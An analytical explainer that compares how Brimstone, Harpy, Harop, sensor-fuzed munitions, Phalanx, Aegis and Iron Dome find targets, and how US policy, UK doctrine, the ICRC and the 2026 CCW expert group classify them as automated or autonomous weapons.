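# Automated or autonomous? How Brimstone, Harpy, Phalanx and similar weapons are classified

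## What do these weapons do after a person launches or activates them?

Several weapons now in service can find and strike a target without further help from the people who launched or activated them. Brimstone, a British air-launched missile, can fly to an area where a pilot expects armoured vehicles and pick one out with its own radar. Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, is an expendable uncrewed aircraft that waits over an area before diving on an enemy radar. Phalanx is a gun mounting that defends warships against incoming missiles. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017) traces automatic air defence back to the Mark 56, an American system of the Second World War, and counts at least 89 countries with automatic air defences.

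After a person launches or activates one of these weapons, its sensor takes readings of the surroundings and a computer compares them with a target profile (the stored set of sensor characteristics that the weapon treats as a target). If they match, the weapon strikes. Although these weapons share this basic process, governments and analysts call some of them automated and others autonomous, and they disagree about which are which.

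People usually call a weapon automated if it follows preset rules, so that its response to a given input is predictable, and autonomous if it has some freedom to choose. Federico Borsari, writing for the think tank CEPA, says an automatic weapon can only run through a set sequence against a chosen category of target, whereas an autonomous weapon adjusts to its surroundings, so one input can lead to a range of outputs. Borsari's examples of automatic weapons include mines, shells with proximity fuzes and missiles that home on radar emissions.

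As Sari (2026) points out in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, most definitions instead classify a weapon system as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without human intervention. This test does not require the weapon to adapt or learn. According to Sari, the common working assumption is that autonomous weapons do not define their own sets of targets and only match what they sense against a profile that people wrote. So a weapon can follow rigid rules and still hit a vehicle that no person picked out, which makes it automated on the first test and autonomous on the second.

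The same four questions can be asked of each weapon, whatever its label: what does a person decide beforehand, what does the sensor search for, what is left for the machine to determine, and can anyone still call off the strike? On the last question, military writers distinguish a human "in the loop", who must approve each attack, from a human "on the loop", who watches and can intervene. A weapon with a human on the loop is operator-supervised. A fire-and-forget munition needs no human guidance after launch.

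Much of the public information comes from manufacturers, but Watts and Bode (2023), in *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue (v.1)*, warn that armed forces keep their rules for operating these weapons secret, so a weapon may have automated features that its owners have never fielded.

### Brimstone

Brimstone came out of a long British search to replace the BL755 cluster bomb, which pilots had to drop close to Soviet air defences. In 1992, the Ministry of Defence reissued its requirement for a completely autonomous weapon that worked by day and night in all weathers and could be released from a safe distance, according to Think Defence, a British website on military equipment. The missile entered service with the Royal Air Force (RAF) on 31 March 2005.

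The original Brimstone carries a radar seeker that works at 94 gigahertz, a wavelength of about three millimetres, which is short enough to give a detailed image of a vehicle. Before release, the pilot enters the coordinates of the search area, the altitude, a mode of attack, and the distances at which the missile should start searching, stop searching and destroy itself. The start distance lets the missile pass over friendly troops before it begins to search. After launch, the aircraft turns away and the missile flies to the search area on autopilot. The radar starts looking for a target only when the missile arrives, which is called lock-on after launch. The software compares the radar returns with a library of targets and can distinguish a tank from a truck, a building or a tree. It rejects anything outside the set parameters and chooses the point of impact to suit the type of vehicle.

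In an area attack, the pilot fires a salvo of three to twelve missiles, and each has a different set of targets, depending on its position, its number and the order of release. In a column attack, three to six missiles attack the vehicles in sequence. MBDA, the manufacturer, reported a sea trial in which one button press launched several missiles at a group of small boats inside a defined area. The missiles destroyed three boats and left neutral vessels nearby undamaged.

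In this indirect mode, the pilot chooses a place and a kind of vehicle, and the missile's software selects the individual vehicle. The RAF also describes a direct mode, in which the pilot picks the target through the aircraft's sight before firing. Published accounts of the radar-guided missile mention no means of recalling it. In flight, it is limited by what the pilot entered beforehand. Think Defence notes that the missile's true range is classified and reports figures of 8 km for the original, 12 km in Polish material on a later ground-launched version, and up to 60 km elsewhere.

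In Iraq and Afghanistan, British forces needed a small, precise weapon that could hit targets other than armour and kept a person in the loop to satisfy strict rules of engagement. MBDA therefore added a second seeker, which follows laser light reflected from the target. The contract dates from August 2007, and the dual-mode missile entered service in December 2008. Someone in the aircraft or on the ground picks the target by pointing the laser at it. The crew can select radar, laser, or both from the cockpit.

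Boulanin and Verbruggen describe Dual-Mode Brimstone as a missile that is given a target area instead of a specific target and has no human-in-the-loop mode, and they treat the laser as an optional extra. Think Defence describes the laser, and the person operating it, as the purpose of the upgrade. Both descriptions fit the hardware, because the upgrade kept the radar-only mode, which is the one Boulanin and Verbruggen describe. How much a person chooses depends on a cockpit setting, so knowing that an attack used this missile is not enough to know how much a person chose.

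The RAF used both kinds of guidance over Libya in 2011. For most of the campaign, crews relied on the dual-mode version with laser guidance, and in July one such missile destroyed a tank in an alleyway without damaging the buildings around it. On 15 September, two Tornado aircraft fired the radar-guided version in combat for the first time, launching 22 missiles, 12 of them in a single salvo, at armoured vehicles near Sebha. British forces fired 230 Brimstones in Iraq and Syria between November 2014 and September 2016, and Ukrainian forces have launched them from trucks since 2022, but the figures and footage that Think Defence collects do not distinguish between the guidance modes.

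### Harpy and Harop

Harpy, made by Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), searches for air defence radars. IAI's brochure *HARPY* (2025) describes it as "a fully autonomous and independent weapon system" with over 40 years of operational experience. That figure may be too high, since Boulanin and Verbruggen date the first generation of loitering munitions to the late 1980s and early 1990s.

According to IAI, a crew can launch Harpy without prior intelligence on the target's location. Sari describes what happens after launch in a Lieber Institute post, *Target Selection by Machines* (2026). The aircraft flies to a designated area and circles there while its seeker picks up radar emissions. Its computer compares each signature with a stored library of hostile air defence systems, and the aircraft dives if the match is confirmed. If the radar stops emitting, Harpy breaks off the attack, and Watts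 and Bode add that it then resumes circling. The abort is automatic, and if anyone triggers it, it is the enemy operator who turns off the radar.

Before launch, designers and operators have decided that active hostile radars are military targets, assembled the library of radar signals and set how closely a detected signal must match it. The crew has also set the search area. But none of them knows which radar Harpy will hit, or whether it will find one. Operators can give the newer Harpy NG an order of priority, with a secondary target to attack, or a designated place to ditch, if it does not find the first.

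Watts and Bode list a range of 200 km and an endurance of nine hours for Harpy. Boulanin and Verbruggen give the same nine hours for Harpy NG, whose designers set out to extend the endurance, so the original probably stayed up for less. Whether anyone can intervene also depends on the version. Boulanin and Verbruggen describe the original as completely autonomous after launch but say Harpy NG also has a human-in-the-loop mode, and Watts and Bode mention a data link that IAI developed for remote target designation. The 2025 brochure still advertises Harpy as fire-and-forget and claims success in combat, though it names no engagement.

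IAI developed Harop from Harpy. It carries a camera that works in daylight and infrared, and an operator watches the video at a ground station. After Harop reaches its holding area, the operator directs it towards the target area, selects a target on the video and orders the attack. Harop then tracks the target and dives. According to Boulanin and Verbruggen, the operator can abort the attack until a few seconds before impact and send the aircraft back to loitering. IAI showed Harop publicly in 2009. An early FlightGlobal report gave its endurance as six hours, and IAI now advertises nine.

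Sources disagree on whether Harop can also attack without the operator. Boulanin and Verbruggen list it as one of only four operational loitering munitions that can find, track and attack targets in complete autonomy. They add that this mode seems to be reserved for attacks on air defences, in which Harop would behave much like an anti-radar missile. It would need a seeker that detects radar emissions to do this. Airforce Technology reports that it has one alongside the camera, but Naval News' *Loitering Munitions* reports that the camera replaced the radio-frequency seeker.

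IAI's publications favour the second account. IAI's *MINI HARPY* (2025) presents that smaller aircraft as the only loitering munition with both kinds of seeker, which would be false if Harop had both. IAI's announcement of a naval version contrasts an autonomous Harpy with a "man-in-the-loop" Harop. The Harop brochure, IAI's *HAROP* (2025), is slightly less clear. It describes an aircraft that finds and identifies targets without prior intelligence and plans its own route of attack, but it also lists "man-in-the-loop attack" directly below "autonomous platform operation". Most likely, Harop flies and searches by itself and a person approves the strike. Reports of a fully autonomous mode may describe an earlier configuration or may confuse Harop with Harpy.

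According to Boulanin and Verbruggen, Azerbaijan used Harop against six Armenian targets in Nagorno-Karabakh in April 2016, including a bus carrying volunteers, and reportedly kept a human in the loop. Azerbaijani forces used it again in 2020 to destroy Armenian air defences. An autonomous mode would have been most useful for that kind of mission, but Watts and Bode do not record which mode the forces used.

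### Sensor-fuzed munitions

A sensor-fuzed shell or bomb releases submunitions over an area. Each submunition scans the ground beneath it only while it falls, and fires only if its sensors detect something that resembles a vehicle. *Munitions Employing Sensor-fuzed Submunitions* (Jenzen-Jones, 2021) describes the main types.

The German SMArt 155 is an unguided artillery shell that reached the German Army around 2000. The gunners choose where to aim it, and its two submunitions drop out over that point and descend by parachute. Each rotates as it falls, so its infrared and radar sensors scan the ground in a tightening spiral. They can search 35,000 square metres. When the readings match a stored target profile, an explosive charge drives a slug of metal down through the target's thin roof armour. A submunition that finds no match destroys itself at a set height, and if that fails, its battery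 runs out.

The US CBU-105 does the same on a larger scale. It is a bomb with a guidance kit that corrects for wind, and it carries 40 disc-shaped warheads, four in each of ten canisters. A small rocket spins each canister and flings the warheads outwards, and each warhead scans its own patch of ground with infrared and laser sensors. A warhead that detects no valid target destroys itself eight seconds after release or about 15 metres above the ground. People play no part after the bomb leaves the aircraft, and they would probably have too little time to intervene.

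The target profiles these shells use can be quite crude. On BONUS, a similar Swedish-French shell, the computer rejects an object that is too high, too low or too wide, or whose heat signature falls outside set limits. Jenzen-Jones notes that older models still in service have only a limited ability to distinguish military from civilian vehicles, though recent ones do it better. Avoiding civilian vehicles therefore depends in large part on where and when the crew chooses to fire.

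American aircraft dropped 16 CBU-105s near Kirkuk in northern Iraq in April 2003, after an air controller on the ground requested them to attack vehicles, guns and troops along a four-kilometre ridge. SMArt 155 had not been used in combat when Jenzen-Jones wrote in October 2021. Germany has since supplied it to Ukraine, whose gunners have fired it at Russian vehicles. A sensor-fuzed munition has only one setting, so we know how these weapons operated in both wars.

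### Phalanx, Aegis and Iron Dome

Air defence systems stay in place while targets come to them, and a crew sits beside them throughout. Boulanin and Verbruggen found two modes of engagement across these systems. In one, an operator must approve every launch. In the other, the system fires by itself within set parameters while the operator watches and can stop it.

Phalanx entered service with the US Navy in 1980, and more than twenty other states have since adopted it. Sari describes it as searching for objects, evaluating threats, firing, and checking whether the target has been destroyed, all without input from an operator. The computer tests whether an object is coming closer, whether its predicted path would hit the ship, and whether its speed lies between two limits, which the crew can adjust by hand. Any object that passes all three tests is a target. Short-range systems of this type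 seldom carry the electronic interrogators that recognise friendly aircraft, so they identify targets almost entirely by movement. At sea Phalanx can also engage fast attack boats, but its land-based version fires only at projectiles in the air, apparently because mistakes on land would have worse consequences. Boulanin and Verbruggen assume that operators normally supervise Phalanx, as a last line of defence that has to react in seconds, but they stress that armed forces publish little on the subject.

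Aegis is a much larger combat system that a warship uses for both attack and defence. Its fully automatic mode is for self-defence against anti-ship cruise missiles. Outside that mode, people decide whether to fire, as the crew of the USS *Vincennes* did in 1988 when they mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking aircraft and shot it down.

Israel has used Iron Dome against rockets and artillery shells since March 2011. A battery has a radar, a control centre and three or four launchers, each with up to 20 interceptors, and is effective to about 70 km, according to CSIS's *Iron Dome (Israel)*. The computer works out where each rocket will land, and the battery does not fire at those heading for open ground. According to Defense Update's *Iron Dome Battle management Demonstrated*, the computer calculates over 800 possible interceptions for each remaining target within a few seconds, taking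 account of no-fire zones and friendly aircraft, and proposes the best one to the operator.

Published accounts contradict each other on whether an operator must approve Iron Dome's decision to fire. Mosaic's *How Israel’s Breakthrough Missile-Defense System Came to Be* (2018) says the developers left people out of that decision. Short-range fire from Gaza would leave less than fifteen seconds to respond, so an automated system would make the choice while five soldiers monitored it from a trailer, with no time to press a button. Israel Today reports that the final decision always lies with the soldiers and that one of them pushes the firing switch. Its interview with an operator called Elisha, who describes having to decide "in a flash" which rockets to take down, supports at least part of this. The abstract of Block's legal study, *A Laws of War Review of Contemporary Land-Based Missile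 Defence System*, calls Iron Dome both automated and human-in-the-loop.

Boulanin and Verbruggen write that the choice of mode depends on the nature of the threat and how close it is, which would reconcile these accounts. Warning times make this plausible. DW's *How Israel's air defense system works* reports that Israelis have 15 to 90 seconds to reach shelter, depending on their distance from Gaza, and a person has time to make a decision in 90 seconds but not in 15. Mosaic's account concerns the shortest-range fire, and the word "always" is Israel Today's, not the operator's. Iron Dome therefore very probably has an automatic mode, and crews probably approve many interceptions themselves. The proportion is not public, nor is the mode used for the more than 1,000 interceptions that Block counts in the 2012 and 2014 campaigns. Israeli air defence crews interviewed after the war with Iran,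 in Ynetnews' *‘Failures happen, you can’t stop’*, still had five soldiers in the control trailer on a typical shift, but the size of a crew does not show who or what fires.

The table sets the seven weapons side by side, with sensor-fuzed munitions as one entry.

| Weapon | A person settles beforehand | The sensor searches for | The machine determines | Can a person still stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
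| Brimstone | Radar mode: search area, target type, limits. Laser mode: the target itself | Radar image of a vehicle, or reflected laser light | Radar mode: which vehicle, and where to hit it. Laser mode: the path to the marked spot | Radar mode: no published means. Laser mode: a person guides it |
| Harpy | Area, signature library, required closeness of match | Radar emissions | Which radar to attack, and when | Original: no. Harpy NG reportedly has an operator mode |
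| Harop | Area; the operator picks the target during flight | Camera and infrared image | Flight, tracking and dive; a fully autonomous mode is disputed | Yes, until seconds before impact |
| Sensor-fuzed munitions | Aim point and time of firing | Heat, radar or laser profile of a vehicle | Whether to fire, and at which vehicle | No |
| Phalanx | Activation, speed limits | Fast objects on course for the ship | Which object to fire at, and when | Yes, under supervision |
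| Aegis | Activation, choice of mode | Aircraft and missiles, by path and speed | Automatic mode: which missiles to engage | Yes; outside automatic mode a person approves each launch |
| Iron Dome | Activation, protected areas, choice of mode | Rockets and shells, by predicted point of impact | Which rockets threaten a protected area, and the best interception; in automatic mode, the launch | Yes in principle; accounts conflict on whether each launch needs approval |

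## How do states classify them?

Most official definitions depend on who selects the target, but governments disagree about what counts as selecting. If a pilot enters a search area and a type of vehicle, and Brimstone's software then picks out one tank, either the pilot or the software could be said to have selected it. The United States, the United Kingdom and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) each apply a different standard. The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) in Geneva, which drafts texts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), spent 2024 to 2026 looking for wording that every state could accept.

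### The United States

The US Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, defines a weapon system as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets "without further intervention by an operator". The definition expressly includes operator-supervised weapons, so a weapon that can fire without its crew is autonomous even if the crew can override it. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, treat this definition as the model of a standard view that many states and organisations share. The present version of the directive dates from 25 January 2023, and Lundgren and Wood still quote it in a draft of November 2026.

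The directive also has a category of semi-autonomous weapons, which Sari quotes as those "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Fire-and-forget and lock-on-after-launch munitions can belong to this category even if they find the target by themselves. The people who fire them must use tactics and procedures that make it as likely as possible that only the operator's chosen targets are in the seeker's view when it switches on.

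Two weapons with similar sensors can therefore fall into different categories. The American HARM missile homes on radar emissions, as Harpy does. But a crew fires HARM at a radar they have already identified, so in Sari's view homing only improves the missile's aim at a target that people selected. Harpy's crew does not know which radar the weapon will hit. Under the directive, HARM used in this way is semi-autonomous and Harpy is autonomous.

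Brimstone can be semi-autonomous or autonomous, depending on how it is used. With laser guidance it is semi-autonomous, because a person marks the target. In radar mode, its classification depends on what the crew knew. If they had located a particular column and drew the search area so that the missile would find nothing else, it fits the semi-autonomous definition. If they only expected to find armour somewhere in the area, the missile selected the target and was autonomous. Sari similarly argues that, for seekers in general, once the settings allow a seeker to acquire any member of a class within a search area, the weapon is no longer clearly just homing on a chosen target.

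Sensor-fuzed munitions raise the same problem with groups. When American aircraft attacked Iraqi forces on the ridge near Kirkuk with CBU-105s, those forces seem to have been a specific target group, although nobody decided which vehicle each warhead would hit. The definition doesn't limit the size of a group, and a larger group leaves more of the target selection to the munition.

Air defence systems are easier to classify. Phalanx, and Aegis and Iron Dome in their automatic modes, are operator-supervised autonomous weapons under the directive, because they can fire without any action by the crew but the crew can stop them. When the crew approves each launch, an operator has selected the target, so the system is semi-autonomous.

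In September 2025, the United States presented part of this scheme in Geneva in a working paper, CCW/GGE.1/2025/WP.6, which argues for excluding homing munitions from the characterization of LAWS. According to Sari's account of the argument, an operator who fires a lock-on-after-launch missile generally expects it to lock on to the intended target, so a person has selected the target even if the missile has not yet detected it. This is persuasive when the missile is fired at a tank that the crew has seen, but much weaker when a Brimstone is sent to search an area for tanks, because the crew may have no particular tank in mind.

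The paper leaves out mines because, the United States observed, the group had not focused on them and another CCW agreement, Amended Protocol II, already regulates them. Neither reason concerns how mines select targets, so they leave open whether mines are autonomous. *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), counts them among weapons with autonomous functions because they operate by themselves once someone has armed them. Sari's counterargument is that a typical mine compares nothing and merely reacts to whatever sets it off. If so, a sensor-fuzed shell is better described as autonomous than a mine is, because it checks each object against a profile and can reject it.

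### The United Kingdom

In 2017, the British Ministry of Defence adopted a far stricter test. Its doctrine on unmanned aircraft, which Lundgren and Wood quote, defined autonomous systems as those "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". It also stated that the United Kingdom had no fully autonomous weapon systems and did not intend to develop any.

None of the seven weapons comes close to meeting this standard. Brimstone can recognise a tank, but it cannot understand why a commander wants the tank destroyed. The Royal Air Force could therefore keep firing it in radar mode without breaking the pledge. The same ministry asked for an autonomous weapon in the 1992 requirement that led to Brimstone, so it evidently meant something much weaker by "autonomous" then.

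British diplomats applied similar reasoning to Phalanx in April 2018. According to Sari, they told the GGE that systems like Phalanx can detect a target using parameters a controller has specified, but cannot both detect and select a target based on their own reasoning. On Sari's reading, they see little concern in states automating detection but think automating selection may be more troubling.

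Phalanx's computer detects approaching objects and also determines which one to fire at. This counts as selecting a target unless selection requires some kind of reasoning beyond applying preset criteria. The US definition has no such requirement, so Phalanx is an autonomous weapon under US policy, whereas the British account treats it as a detector with a gun attached.

In 2022 the ministry replaced the 2017 doctrine with a publication on air power. Lundgren and Wood describe the new definition as softer, though still narrower than the American one. The pledge also changed and now covers "armed autonomous aircraft systems", which the United Kingdom says it neither possesses nor intends to develop. A gun on a warship is outside that pledge under any definition of autonomy, and a missile such as Brimstone probably is too. In 2023 the United Kingdom joined the United States and five other countries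 in proposing draft articles that refer to identifying, selecting and engaging targets, which is closer to the American approach than to a test of understanding.

### The Red Cross

The ICRC introduced the idea of critical functions in 2014 to separate the automation that raises legal and ethical concerns from functions such as navigation. Its fuller 2015 definition covers weapons that can select and attack targets without human intervention. Sari reports that, for the ICRC, to select a target means to "search for or detect, identify, track" it, and to attack a target means to use force against it, which includes intercepting or damaging it. Switzerland adopted the definition word for word in 2016. The ICRC's current version is shorter but still covers weapons that select and engage one or more targets without human intervention.

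The 2015 wording removes the British distinction between detecting and selecting, because it treats detection as part of selection. Under it, Phalanx is autonomous, as are Harpy, sensor-fuzed munitions, radar-guided Brimstone and the automatic modes of Aegis and Iron Dome. Read literally, the definition could also include a homing missile fired at one known tank, since the missile's seeker has to search for the tank, detect it and track it. The United States wanted to exclude such missiles, and much of the drafting in Geneva was about how to do so without also excluding Harpy.

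### The Geneva drafts

The group agreed in 2019 that autonomy "in the identification, selection or engagement of a target" was an essential characteristic of these weapons. The word "or" meant that autonomy in any one of these functions could be enough. Most later drafts required a system to perform all the listed functions, so each function added to the list gave states another possible reason to argue that their weapons were not covered.

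Sari traces the changes through the Chair's successive drafts, known as the rolling text. In August 2024 the text covered systems that can "identify, select and engage a target", or support those tasks. By November the wording was "identify and/or select, and engage". In May 2025 the Chair dropped "identify", reasoning that a system normally has to identify a target before selecting it, so "select" included both. Many delegations approved because the shorter list left fewer loopholes. Others replied that identification and selection are separate steps in military targeting, and that merging them could blur the boundary with weapons outside the group's mandate.

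The ICRC, which had treated identification as part of selection ten years earlier, then proposed restoring the word "identify" and defining it. To identify would mean to scan the surroundings for potential targets and match a person or object against a target profile set in advance. This is a fair description of what Harpy does while it circles. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, restored "identify" but left out the definition. It added that a system still counts if a human operator "sets the parameters of the target(s)". Under that sentence, Harpy would not be excluded from the category because its operators load its library of radar signals, and Brimstone would not be excluded because its pilots enter a type of vehicle.

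But ordinary guided missiles also recognise targets from stored parameters. At the session in March 2026, some delegations warned that the wording would cover existing weapons such as fire-and-forget and homing missiles, which armed forces can use lawfully. On 5 March the Chair added an exclusion for cases where a person "chooses the specific target(s)". By 5 June, the exclusion applied when the personnel planning, deciding upon or carrying out an attack determine "the specific target or group of targets".

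Adding groups widened the exclusion, and delegations argued about it on 31 August, the first day of the final session. The machine-made transcript, United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), records Germany's view that the characterization should be broad rather than too narrow. Germany was open to a Brazilian amendment that might address concerns about excluding fire-and-forget systems. Ireland called the exclusion a loophole. Its delegate argued that the operator's original judgement about the target becomes less reliable the longer a weapon operates and the further it travels. This matters far more for an aircraft that can circle for nine hours than for a CBU-105 warhead, which destroys itself within seconds if it finds no target.

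The other argument was about where to put the word "specific". The Chair suggested "specific group of targets", while the ICRC, Panama, Colombia and Bangladesh preferred "group of specific targets". Bangladesh explained that under the Chair's version a system might still pick out individual targets within the group, whereas the alternative would require a person to have determined each one. The vehicles on the ridge in the Kirkuk attack were arguably a specific group, so the Chair's version would exclude that attack. The alternative would exclude it only if someone had picked out each vehicle beforehand, which the published account does not suggest.

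### The report of September 2026

The GGE adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) reproduces the characterization in paragraph 25, which describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as "a combination of one or more weapons and ...". The system must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" both "in a way that results in loss of life" and "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

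The exclusion almost certainly survived. On the day of adoption, the Chair displayed paragraph 25 and recorded how the group understood it. According to a machine-made United Nations transcript, sub-paragraph (a) still contained the exclusion, with the wording "specific group of targets". The Chair explained that this means a group that the personnel themselves have determined, such as a particular formation they have identified. A system remains within the characterization if the personnel have chosen only a category and the system determines which objects within it to engage. The Chair mentioned no limit on how long the personnel's choice stays valid.

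Under this explanation, Harpy falls within the characterization because its operators choose a category of radars and an area. For Brimstone and sensor-fuzed munitions, the classification again depends on the attack. They fall within the characterization when a crew fires into an area where it expects suitable vehicles, but not when the crew fires at a formation it has identified.

The exclusion is in some tension with the paragraph's opening words. The Chair stressed that "capable of" applies to everything after it, and that the group had considered and rejected wording based on a system's purpose or primary function. A dual-mode Brimstone therefore qualifies even while a crew is guiding it by laser, because it could also search by radar. Yet the exclusion depends on what people determine in a particular attack. The Chair answered that states must read the provisions together, which seems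 to mean that the missile can be a LAWS on one flight and not on the next.

The reference to loss of life was also new, as the main sentence of the June draft had nothing like it. South Korea had asked for a mention of lethal force, while Ireland and New Zealand feared that it would upset the compromise or narrow the scope. The test is capability, so a weapon need not kill anyone in a given use to meet it. Phalanx at sea qualifies because it can fire at crewed boats. Iron Dome is harder to classify because it intercepts rockets and shells, which have nobody aboard. Falling debris from its interceptions might still kill people, and Lundgren and Wood think the wording is broad enough to cover that.

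The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called the July draft of paragraph 25 "workable and principled" and urged states not to narrow it. The Chair described it as only a working characterization, and Turkey stated for the record that it was descriptive and did not prejudge future understandings. It does not require any state to reclassify a weapon.

According to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), the CCW's Seventh Review Conference decided on 21 November 2026 to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" without settling its legal status, after Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". The experts will continue drafting until 2028 and recommend whether the text should be legally binding, according to *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), from the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞.

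The table gives the results of the four tests for each of the seven weapons. Entries marked "stated" come from a government's own statement about the weapon, and those marked "implied" follow from a government's general pledge. The author reached all unmarked entries by applying the definition.

| Weapon | US Directive 3000.09 | UK test of 2017 | Red Cross definition | GGE report of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
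| Brimstone, radar mode | Semi-autonomous against a target or group the crew selected; otherwise autonomous | Not autonomous (implied) | Autonomous | Outside if the crew determined a specific target or group; otherwise inside |
| Brimstone, laser mode | Semi-autonomous | Not autonomous (implied) | Not autonomous | Outside for that attack |
| Harpy | Autonomous | Not autonomous | Autonomous | Inside |
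| Harop, operator selects the target | Semi-autonomous | Not autonomous | Not autonomous | Outside for that attack |
| Sensor-fuzed munitions | Semi-autonomous against a selected group; otherwise autonomous | Not autonomous | Autonomous | Outside if the crew determined a specific group; otherwise inside |
| Phalanx | Autonomous, operator-supervised | Detects targets but does not select them (stated, 2018) | Autonomous | Inside at sea; uncertain for the land version, which fires only at projectiles |
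| Aegis, automatic mode | Autonomous, operator-supervised | Not autonomous | Autonomous | Probably inside |
| Iron Dome, automatic mode | Autonomous, operator-supervised | Not autonomous | Autonomous | Uncertain, because its targets carry no people |

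## Why do analysts disagree about Brimstone and Harpy?

Harpy and radar-guided Brimstone both search an area for something that matches a target profile. Yet Harpy is the usual example of an autonomous weapon, while Brimstone is seldom called one. In *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Scharre and Horowitz (2015) named only two fully autonomous weapons in service: Harpy and the PMK-2, a sea mine that releases a torpedo when a ship passes. They did not include Brimstone, which had been in service for nearly ten years.

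Justin Bronk, an air power specialist at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, considers the original version of Brimstone the nearest thing to a fully autonomous weapon in the war in Ukraine. In RUSI's *Ukraine drone warfare reignites the race for killer robots*, he says it can find and kill tanks or other vehicles in a grid that its operators assign.

Analysts disagree partly because they use the word "autonomous" differently. Missile engineers call a weapon autonomous if it finds its assigned target unaided. Boulanin and Verbruggen warn in their survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) that the word means something else in the debate on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). Analysts also disagree about which features should decide how a weapon is classified. Some ask whether a person or a machine chose the target, some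 look at how widely the weapon searches, and others ask whether it can learn.

### Who chose the target?

Paul Scharre, a principal author of the original 2012 US directive, and Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, follow the directive in calling a weapon semi-autonomous if a person has chosen its target or target group. One of their examples is the Wren, a German torpedo of the Second World War. After a submarine crew fired it at a ship, the torpedo ran straight for 400 metres, then switched on two underwater microphones and steered towards the noise of the propeller. It counts as semi-autonomous because the crew had chosen the ship and the microphones only corrected their aim. Harpy's crew, by contrast, launches it without a particular radar in mind.

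The SIPRI survey sorts weapons in a similar way. Guided munitions travel to targets that people assigned in advance, whereas loitering weapons such as Harpy go to an area and look for a target. Boulanin and Verbruggen list Dual-Mode Brimstone as a guided munition but say it functions "very much like loitering weapons". It was the only guided munition in service in 2017 that they thought had any autonomy in selecting targets.

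Scharre and Horowitz argue that a person must have chosen a guided munition's target because the weapon can't search a wide area. If its seeker switches on with no target in view, it will probably run out of fuel and fail, so a crew would fire it only at something they had already found. This argument is convincing for the Wren but less so for Brimstone, which is worth firing into a search area whenever the crew has good reason to expect suitable vehicles there.

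One of Scharre's own examples shows how much a weapon's category can depend on what its crew knows. In the 1980s the US Navy had an anti-ship version of the Tomahawk missile, meant to attack Soviet ships beyond the horizon. According to Scharre, in *Autonomy, “Killer Robots,” and Human Control in the Use of Force*, the Navy had no good way of directing the missile's search. With better information, he writes, the same missile would have been a homing missile and not a wide-area search weapon.

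Lundgren and Wood dislike definitions that make a weapon's classification depend on how it is used. They criticize a different definition, under which an armed drone would stop being an autonomous weapon whenever its operators sent it only to observe, but the objection applies here too. A defender could reply that if the worry is about how people use weapons, the category should depend on use. Lundgren and Wood concede that there may be good arguments on both sides.

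Mark Gubrud, a physicist who had debated the subject with Scharre and Horowitz, attacks the idea of a selected group. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Gubrud (2015) points out that the US directive doesn't explain how a person must specify a group (by location, type, behaviour or something else) or what happens if the weapon finds several targets and can hit only one. Gubrud's example is the Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile, which the Pentagon classed as semi-autonomous although it can search for an enemy fleet and identify the one ship it will attack without contact with a person. Gubrud remarks that even the Terminator might qualify as semi-autonomous if a human only has to nominate the target.

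Gubrud also argues from how seekers recognise targets. The software scores how closely incoming signals match a stored description, and the missile attacks if the score passes a threshold. The threshold can't require complete certainty, because the missile would then never hit anything, so after launch the software must always determine, perhaps wrongly, whether an object is the target. Gubrud calls this a machine decision even when the missile hits what its crew intended, which "just means it hasn't malfunctioned (yet)." Gubrud concludes that any weapon operating without further human intervention is autonomous, including ordinary missiles that lock on after launch.

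Any seeker can make mistakes, as the argument about recognition shows, but hitting something other than the intended target is different from having no intended target. If a crew fires at a tank they have seen and the missile hits a bus, they can say what went wrong. If they send a Brimstone to search an area for tanks, they may have no particular tank in mind to compare the result with. Gubrud's point about groups holds in that second case, because the crew chose only the group and left the missile to select a vehicle from it.

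Scharre and Horowitz reply that if homing counts as selecting, autonomous weapons have existed since the Second World War and the debate is "a lot of fuss for nothing". They assume that autonomous weapons generally do not exist yet, and conclude that a definition covering large numbers of existing weapons is almost certainly wrong. Gubrud answers that the fuss is about future weapons and that a treaty could list exceptions for older ones. Another reason to doubt the assumption, from Lundgren and Wood, is that a definition should be neutral on whether the thing it defines already exists. That seems right, since people need a definition to find out whether it exists.

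The word "select" is unclear. *The Problem of Defining Autonomous Weapons* (Conn, 2016) quotes Heather Roff, then a researcher at Arizona State University, asking of the US definition, "Is it 'detect' or 'select'?" If detecting a target counts as selecting it, every homing missile selects its target. Sari takes "select" in its everyday sense of choosing among alternatives by some criterion, which gives unexpected results. A Brimstone that meets a column of ten vehicles has more to choose between than a Harpy that meets a single radar. Phalanx ranks its targets, generally engaging the most imminent threat first. A sensor-fuzed submunition rejects objects that don't fit its profile, but published accounts do not describe it comparing one suitable vehicle with another.

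Brimstones fired in a salvo also divide the targets among themselves. Bronk says they communicate so that two missiles do not hit the same vehicle, whereas the method Think Defence describes would not require communication. In both accounts, the crew does not assign a vehicle to each missile.

Scharre and Horowitz class sensor-fuzed weapons with guided munitions. Such a weapon can't search over several kilometres, so in their view the crew must know exactly which group of vehicles they are attacking. But the difficulty about groups remains. The CBU-105s that American aircraft dropped near Kirkuk, for example, carried a total of 640 warheads.

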